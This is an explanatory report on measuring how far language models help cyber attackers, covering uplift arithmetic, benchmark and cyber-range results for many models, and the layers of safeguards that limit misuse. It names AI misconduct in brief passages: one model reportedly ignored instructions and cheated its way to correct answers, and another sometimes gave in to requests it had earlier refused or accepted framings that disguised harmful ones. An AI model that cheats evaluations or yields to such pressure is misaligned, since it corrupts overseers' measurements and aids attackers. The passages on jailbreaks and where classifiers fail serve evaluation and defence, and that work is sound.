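# How much different language models help cyber attackers, and what safeguards and adversarial prompts change

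## What misuse uplift is and what it can depend on

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to write prose and code on request. Security teams use these models to find weaknesses in the software and networks they protect. Attackers use them for much of the same work, such as gathering information about a target, looking for flaws, and writing or repairing code. Models from different companies differ in what they can do and which requests they refuse, so an attacker's choice of model may matter.

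Misuse uplift is an attacker's success rate with the model minus the baseline, which is the success rate the same attacker could achieve with the tools already available. If an attacker succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts without a model and 30 of 100 with one, the uplift is 20 percentage points. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that over 100 experts helped to guide, similarly defines an uplift study as one that compares how people perform a task with a model and under a relevant baseline, such as internet access without AI.

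An uplift figure means little without a stated baseline, which is what attackers could do without the model. The baseline can include search engines, manuals, existing hacking software and other companies' models, and the stronger it is, the less the model can add. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting the control group use web search, documentation and other common resources, because withholding them would make the model look more helpful than it is. The paper also criticizes reports on red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, for rarely including a baseline. Such a report can show that a model produced dangerous code without showing whether the tester could have found equivalent code by searching.

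Uplift can also depend on the attacker's skill, so that needs stating too. An expert who would succeed anyway has little to gain, and a beginner may not know how to use a correct answer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research organisation RAND. The trial estimated an uplift of 18 points for novices on the easiest task and 5 for technical participants, though its estimates were generally not statistically significant.

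### Units of measurement

Researchers can also divide the two success rates instead of subtracting them. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer this and define uplift as U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H is the performance of people alone. A value of 1 means no gain, and a value of 5 means people perform five times as well with the model. Because the ratio has no units, researchers can compare tasks scored in different ways. If nobody succeeds without the model, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite value as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. The flag is useful, but it is the same for a rise from 0 to 1% as for a rise from 0 to 90%.

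Ratios also make gains from a low baseline look large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices' accuracy was about 5% with ordinary internet access and over 17% with access to language models. That is an increase of about 12 percentage points, to a little over three times the baseline. The study's headline factor is 4.16, apparently a ratio of odds (successes per failure), which is higher than the ratio of percentages. Percentage points show more directly how many more attacks would succeed.

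A model may save an attacker time or help the attacker complete more steps of an attack that still fails, so studies should measure more than success. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured gains of this kind among 40 penetration testers, people who attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers formed 20 matched pairs, gave one member of each pair a language model, and had everyone work for eight hours on identical copies of a simulated network. They counted each tester's distinct findings, scored them by severity from 1 to 8 points, and recorded how many machines the findings covered. They also counted actions against systems outside the permitted scope.

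Another method grades single answers and needs no human trial. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale AI asks what the user would still have to supply after reading the model's response. If the model only explains a technique, the user must still do the programming and look for a victim. If it supplies working code, only the search for a victim remains. Because the method has no control group, it measures the help a model delivered, not the improvement over a baseline.

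### Three meanings of "which model"

People who ask which model helps attackers most may mean a model family, which is one developer's line of models (such as Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, GLM or Kimi), or a particular version within a family. Versions matter a good deal. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI capabilities of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. A test that compares one company's newest model with another company's model from the year before therefore reflects the difference in release dates as much as the difference between developers.

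Or they may mean the deployment, meaning the model as a company offers it to a group of users, with particular safeguards and access rules. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model in two deployments, so two attackers who report using "Claude" may have had access to quite different help.

Readers can also credit a result to the wrong model family if they go only by the name of the software around the model. The testers in the study by Yu and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but ran it with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from a Chinese developer.

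### Weights, safeguards, jailbreaks and dual use

A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine its output. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A closed-weight model is available only through services that its developer controls or licenses. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall released weights, and that users can remove safeguards more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed-weight one.

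Safeguards come at two levels. A model-level safeguard is a tendency to refuse that the developer trained into the model. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include monitoring, account bans, identity checks and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer avoids all of the developer's system-level safeguards, because the requests never pass through the developer's service.

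A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define the term more strictly, requiring the response to match what unrestricted access to the model would have provided.

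Much of the help that attackers want is dual use, meaning that defenders want it too. Oathout and colleagues give the example of a port scanner, a program that finds the points where a network accepts connections. Criminals use it to find a way in, but security teams also use it to find openings they should close. Refusing such requests therefore hinders defenders as well as attackers. This is less of a problem in, say, the design of chemical weapons, where few people have a good reason to ask for the dangerous details.

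### Five parts of uplift

The uplift an attacker gets from a model depends on the model's capability, how often it refuses requests, how much of the refused help adversarial prompts can recover, the attacker's skill, and what other resources the attacker could use instead.

A model's capability sets the upper limit on its uplift. To measure capability separately from willingness, evaluators need a version of the model that answers every request, which Clymer and colleagues call the pre-mitigation assistant. They define uplift as the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant, so a highly capable model can in principle have low uplift if its safeguards hold.

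How often a model refuses matters to legitimate users as well. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it scored well on a cybersecurity benchmark, and partly because it supported authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions. An attacker has the same reason to prefer a model that rarely refuses, and may accept a somewhat less capable one to avoid refusals.

Adversarial prompting can recover some of the help that safeguards withhold, but it usually places a burden on the attacker. Clymer and colleagues measure this burden in time. If a novice would need 20 days with an unrestricted model to reach a certain chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 15, the novice reaches that chance after 35 days. Whether the safeguards have reduced the risk depends on how many novices would give up before day 35. On this view, a safeguard can be worth having even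 if every persistent attacker eventually defeats it, but a universal jailbreak that spreads publicly could cut the extra time to nearly zero for everyone.

The user's skill determines how much of the available help turns into results. Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model, so that the person's contribution can be separated from the model's. Otherwise, a good result might just be the model's own solution passed along by a human. The study by Yu and colleagues includes all three conditions. Some of the people working with the model gained a foothold on an internal machine of the simulated network, but the model failed to do so when it ran alone for the same length of time. The model ran alone only once, so this is weak evidence of what it could do by itself, but it does suggest that the people were not just relaying the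 model's solutions.

Finally, uplift can depend on the alternatives available to the attacker. A model's marginal uplift is what it adds when the baseline already includes the other models the attacker can use. Bengio and colleagues describe a corresponding idea, marginal risk, which a developer can use to judge the release of an open-weight model against the risk that existing technology already poses. They warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each increase looks acceptable.

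### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the parts combine. An attacker succeeds in 10% of attempts at baseline. Model A would raise this to 40%, but it helps in only 20% of cases and refuses in the rest. Model B would raise it to 25% and always helps. If a refusal simply leaves the attacker at the baseline, then

uplift = share of cases in which the model helps × (success rate with its help − baseline success rate).

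For model A this gives 0.2 × (40 − 10) = 6 points, and for model B it gives 1 × (25 − 10) = 15 points, so the weaker model is more useful to the attacker. If a jailbreak makes A help in 90% of cases, A's uplift rises to 0.9 × (40 − 10) = 27 points and exceeds B's, although neither model has become more capable.

If B is freely available, the baseline rises from 10% to 25%, because an attacker whom A refuses can use B instead. A's marginal uplift is then 0.2 × (40 − 25) = 3 percentage points with its safeguards intact and 0.9 × (40 − 25) = 13.5 percentage points with the jailbreak.

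| Invented case | Baseline success | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, safeguards intact | 10% | 16% | 6 points |
| Model B | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Model A, with jailbreak | 10% | 37% | 27 points |
| Model A, safeguards intact, B freely available | 25% | 28% | 3 points |
| Model A, with jailbreak, B freely available | 25% | 38.5% | 13.5 points |

Marginal uplift also depends on which model is counted first. With A's safeguards intact, the two models together raise the attacker's success from 10% to 28%, a gain of 18 percentage points. If B is counted first, it accounts for 15 of those points and A for 3. If A is counted first, it accounts for 6 and B for 12. A developer may therefore be right that its latest release has low marginal uplift, yet leave out most of the total uplift.

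The arithmetic simplifies real attacks by assuming that refusals waste none of the attacker's time and are equally likely for easy and hard requests. A model could answer most requests and still provide almost no uplift if it answers harmless-looking preliminary questions but refuses the one step on which the attack depends.

### Capability scores and risk

Most published evidence on language models in cyber attacks consists of capability scores, i.e. the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model solves. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that such scores do not measure risk by themselves. They start from ordinary risk assessment, which identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. Choosing a capability to test identifies the hazard, but testing a model for it supplies only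 part of the frequency estimate, since attackers must also find the capability worth adopting. That depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, requires little expertise, or helps them get past defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it permits new kinds of attack, and whether it enables more people to attack.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda give phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords and similar information, as a cautionary example. Language models wrote convincing phishing emails early on, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. An industry group recorded a sharp fall in 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably never the bottleneck, though they acknowledge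 that attackers may have adopted the models gradually. Counts of reported attacks are also a crude measure because they do not show how many victims each attack deceived.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also ran their own test, using 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask an assistant, many of them dual use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024 or earlier, answered between 90% and 99% of the questions and got between 33% and 55% right. Despite these scores, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, because the answers sped up the learning of known techniques but did not greatly reduce costs or guide a complete novice through an attack.

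That rating is out of date because it relied on the observation that users needed existing technical knowledge, which the findings of Sperisen and colleagues for April 2026 contradict. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had expected that more accurate or more accessible models could change their verdict. Their distinction between a score and a risk does not depend on the rating. The invented example illustrates it, since model A has the higher capability but, with its safeguards intact, the lower uplift.

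Capability scores are still useful. The objection that Lukošiūtė and Swanda take most seriously is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threatening, so broad testing gives early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. They accept this, but reply that researchers with limited time still have to set priorities. A low score is also somewhat reassuring, since a model that cannot do a task gives no uplift on it, even if it never refuses. How reassuring it is depends on the quality of the test, because an attacker may build better tools around the model than the evaluators did.

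Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a regression to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on several benchmarks, with a separate set of benchmarks for each domain. For cybersecurity, they suggest combining general programming tests with tests of exploit writing or penetration testing. Evaluators would then reserve slow and expensive human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. However, fitting the regression requires a good number of comparable uplift trials, and Vaccaro and colleagues found the existing ones too few and too inconsistent in method.

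## How far models differ in offensive capability

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publish most of the comparable scores for models' cyber attack capability. Both test models as agents. A program called a scaffold gives the model tools such as a command line, returns the result of each action, and lets the model continue until it finishes or runs out of budget.

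Evaluators remove as many safeguards as they can before measuring capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with three closed-weight American models: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without system-level safeguards, and it downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. All four models kept their model-level safeguards, so occasional refusals could have lowered their scores. The results are therefore close to the pre-mitigation capability that Clymer and colleagues describe, but may be slightly below it. The gap is probably small for GLM-5.2 on exploit building, since the model refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

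### Four kinds of test

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can build exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in other software to make it do something its owner did not intend. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. ExploitBench measures progress with sixteen markers, from reproducing a crash up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The score is the share of markers captured over all the tasks, so a model can score 30% without completing a single exploit. The benchmark covers only V8, and it does not test whether a model can find flaws, because the patch shows where each one is.

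In a capture-the-flag problem, the solver must find a hidden piece of text, the flag, usually by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. CAISI built its benchmark, CTF-Archive, from 285 difficult problems on a teaching platform at Arizona State University. Scoring is simple because the model either finds the flag or does not. However, the problems are small and self-contained, and each is guaranteed to have a solution, which an attacker can't assume about a real system.

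AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, uses 70 of AISI's narrow tasks, which are graded by the human experience they usually require. Technical people with little background in security can typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 require one to three years of experience, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. The tasks include finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Only 8 tasks are at the expert level, so a model that solved one more of them on every attempt would raise its expert score by 12.5 points.

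Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a long sequence of attack steps. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI usually gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and records the average number of steps completed and how many runs complete the full attack.

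The Last Ones is easier than a real company network in several ways. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test getting in. The designers also made sure that at least one route works. There are no defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm, so a clumsy attack that a security team might have stopped early can still succeed. The results can also be hard to interpret because, as AISI points out, a model that stalls may lack the skill for that step or may be unable to sustain a long plan.

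### CAISI's scores in July 2026

CAISI published these scores on 8 July 2026. They are percentages, with standard errors after the plus-or-minus sign.

| Model | Developer | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
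| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | no score | 32 (estimated from a subset) |

The highest-scoring model depends on the task. Mythos Preview has a clear lead on exploit building. GPT-5.5 leads on capture-the-flag problems by 4.9 points, but that difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so the two models may be equally good at these problems. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 show the effect of the task more clearly, with scores less than 3 points apart on ExploitBench and 22 points apart on CTF-Archive.

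An earlier pair of models from the same two companies showed a similar pattern. In CAISI's assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.6% and Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 66.7% on CVE-Bench, which uses known vulnerabilities. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and Opus 4 scored 46.9%. OpenAI's models may have a lasting advantage on capture-the-flag problems, though two pairs of models are not much evidence.

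General ability is a poor guide to these scores. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview scored similarly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions (91.4% and 92.9%), but Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high on ExploitBench.

### CAISI's 400-point scale

CAISI also combines the results of several cyber benchmarks into one number per model, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

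p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI sets the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A model 400 points higher has odds of 2.5, or a success rate of 2.5 / 3.5 ≈ 71%. The same 400 points would raise a success rate of 50% to about 91%, but one of 1% to only about 9%.

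The formula gives each model a single ability number, so the model with the higher number has the better chance on every task. It cannot represent GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview accurately if their order really does change between the two benchmarks. A model's place on the scale therefore depends partly on which benchmarks CAISI includes. On this scale, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

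### The open-weight lag

AISI reached a similar estimate with its own tests. On the 70 narrow tasks, it found GLM-5.2 comparable at all four difficulty levels to Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about as far along as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for cyber tasks even at release.

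AISI concluded from these comparisons that the best open-weight models trailed the closed-weight frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow task results because it has fewer ranges. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

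According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task frontier models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed-weight models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

The actual gap in July was probably larger, because progress had been uneven. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were among the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. The lag is the time since closed-weight models were at GLM-5.2's level, so it doesn't show how much they have improved since then. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether later open-weight models would match the April jump.

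Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 70 full DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help only on tasks that DeepSeek sometimes completes.

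### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights later that month. A joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it more capable than GLM-5.2 but much less capable than the newest American models. On the cyber range The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the range in one of ten runs. Four closed-weight models had already done so, the best two in six and seven of ten runs.

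On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while unnamed top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap was widest at the most dangerous level, arbitrary code execution. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, so its score reflects only partial progress on them, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

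The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but badly on exploits. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, the training data would have contained few advanced exploits, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. Anthropic's safeguards would then have limited the capability of Moonshot's model too. The scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit if Moonshot had simply paid little attention to exploits.

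Z.ai's next model came much closer to the American ones. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice its predecessor's score. On CyberGym, another test of reasoning about vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In trials with universities and security companies, GLM-5.3 also helped find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. This is evidence that the model is useful in practice, but the results do not separate its contribution from that of the specialists who worked with it.

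Other evaluators confirmed the improvement. Japan's AI safety institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the two as close. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see a free competitor, but its finding agrees with the others. GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model had roughly matched the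 April jump in exploit building within the usual lag.

GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. The security research firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed 3 of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but it was behind the leading models. "At least once" is a generous standard, since one success in many runs counts the same as success in every run. In separate tests, the model also repeatedly ignored instructions, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it cheated. Cheating can inflate a score if the model takes a shortcut that a real target would not offer.

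### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights in November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced the amount of hacking data in the model's training before it released the weights. Even so, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on AISI's new ranges. Without a version trained on the full data, nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much capability the reduction removed.

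The new ranges have stronger defences than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of them, Doing Life, as a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and the weaker login methods switched off. Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the same scaffold and standard security tools. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and Kimi as Moonshot offers it to customers. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it.

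*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the range, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but did not finish. Neither model solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, so they were comparable there only in that both failed. These numbers are too small to rank the two models. Kimi's true success rate on Doing Life could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and Mythos 5's from about 3% to 56%.

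Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and AISI gave no equivalent figure for Mythos 5. If the $42 covers only the successful run, and failed runs cost as much, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would pay about $140 per success, which is still very little compared with an expert's wages. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and ruin the next one.

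Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four months after Mythos 5, and its weights came out about five months after. AISI therefore says that the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models has broadly held since July. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects that sometime in 2027, open-weight models will match the best closed-weight models of December 2026.

### The newest closed-weight models

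The most capable models had improved again by the time AISI published the Kimi result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that these two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

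Zero Energy addresses some of the objections to The Last Ones, as it has stronger security controls and its design went through a security review. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the designers also planted no route to compromise, so the models had to find their own. This makes it much harder to argue that ranges only measure whether a model can follow a prepared route. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Without waiting for a test with defenders, the NCSC has advised organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

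The table below lists the published counts of completed attacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the counts for a newer version of Mythos Preview, and Yellow reports the counts for GPT-5.5. Cooling Tower is a second, harder range that AISI used alongside The Last Ones.

| Range | Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
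| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | none |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | Kimi K3.1 Pro | none |
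| Zero Energy | Mythos 5 | none |

The Zero Energy results do not show that OpenAI's models as a group are ahead of Anthropic's. Mythos 5 dates from June and is no longer Anthropic's most capable model, and AISI has not yet published results on this range for the newest models from other companies.

### Family, release date and test conditions

No evaluator has varied model family, release date, token budget and scaffold one at a time, so the exact contribution of each is unknown. Published results suggest that release date matters most. Versions within a single family differ as much as families do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra always solved Zero Energy, while its GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, then 6 of 10 about a month later. In July, GLM-5.2 scored 36 points below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. In August, Z.ai reported a score for GLM-5.3 that was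 33 points above CAISI's score for GLM-5.2.

Model families still differ in offensive capability at any given time. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, did about equally well on capture-the-flag problems, but Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits. The size of its overall advantage is disputed. In its June 2026 review of the public evidence, Epoch AI cites sceptics who note that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The difference between the best closed-weight and the best open-weight families was larger. In July 2026, an attacker with unrestricted access to the leading American models would have had far more capability than one with Kimi K3. However, a ranking of families can go out of date within one or two releases.

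Token budgets especially affect results on the ranges. Yellow reports that performance was still rising when models reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with more money could expect higher success rates than the published ones. The comparison between models seems less sensitive to the budget. When AISI raised the limit on its narrow tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed-weight ones. But the same token budget costs more with some models than with others. At July prices, $85 bought one full range run with Opus 4.6 or almost two with GLM-5.2.

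Evaluators usually give all models the same scaffold, which makes the comparison fair but may suit some models better than others. An attacker would choose the scaffold that works best with their model. The published tests do not show how much this would change the cyber scores, but details of the setup seem to matter. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics benchmarks fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt recommended by Z.ai. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint evaluation two weeks later. A gap of two or three points between models in separate reports is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable.

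Public benchmarks may also overstate some models' abilities, because the problems and their solutions can end up in the training data. There is some evidence of this in CAISI's general programming tests, where GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Training data may not fully explain the difference, because PortBench also sets a different kind of task. But ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are also public, so the real gap in July may have been wider than their scores suggest.

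## How safeguards limit what a model gives an attacker

Evaluators removed as many safeguards as they could before measuring the capabilities above. Ordinary customers get a closed-weight model with its safeguards in place, so an attacker among them gets only the help those safeguards allow. Up to six layers of safeguards can apply to a request: rules on who may use the model, the model's trained refusals, classifiers, a weaker model that answers flagged requests, later monitoring, and account bans.

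Anthropic has described these layers in detail for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company calls the approach defence in depth and says that no layer is perfect alone, but together they make the model very difficult to misuse.

### Access rules and trained refusals

Access rules limit who can send requests to a model. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to everyone, but it offers Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted. The first were members of Project Glasswing, which gives Anthropic's most capable models to companies that defend important software. An attacker without approved access cannot use Mythos 5, so a better prompt doesn't help.

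The rule also shuts out most legitimate security teams, and it fails if an approved user is dishonest or loses control of their account. Its effectiveness depends on how well the developer can identify users. When a US government order barred foreign nationals from using both models in June 2026, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The next layer is the model's trained tendency to refuse, which works fairly well even without other protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the version released in September, reports a test of harmful requests in 16 policy areas, not just cyber. The model on its own responded harmlessly to about 95% of them. With the standing instructions Anthropic adds in its chat app, that rose to over 99%. Trained refusal also hinders legitimate users very little, since the model on its own refused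 none of the harmless requests in a matching test.

The model is less reliable in long conversations. Anthropic's reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes gave in to requests it had earlier refused. It was also somewhat more likely than its predecessor to accept a framing that made a harmful request look legitimate.

### Classifiers

Classifiers add a check that does not depend on the model's own judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a two-stage screen. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model for examination. The results from both stages together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic therefore does not have to run a second language model on every request.

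Anthropic trained the second-stage classifier on harmful cyber exchanges, variants that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

To check the result, Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench with the classifiers switched on. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), on average after 27 turns (steps of the model's work) out of a possible 300, so the model had usually started on the task before it was blocked. Anthropic nonetheless reports in its launch post for the two models that Fable 5 made no progress on the cyber evaluations it ran with blocking on. Those evaluations included no attempts to evade the safeguards. They show that the classifiers detect open requests for help with an attack, which is easier than stopping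 someone who hides their purpose.

### Fable 5's four categories of cyber use

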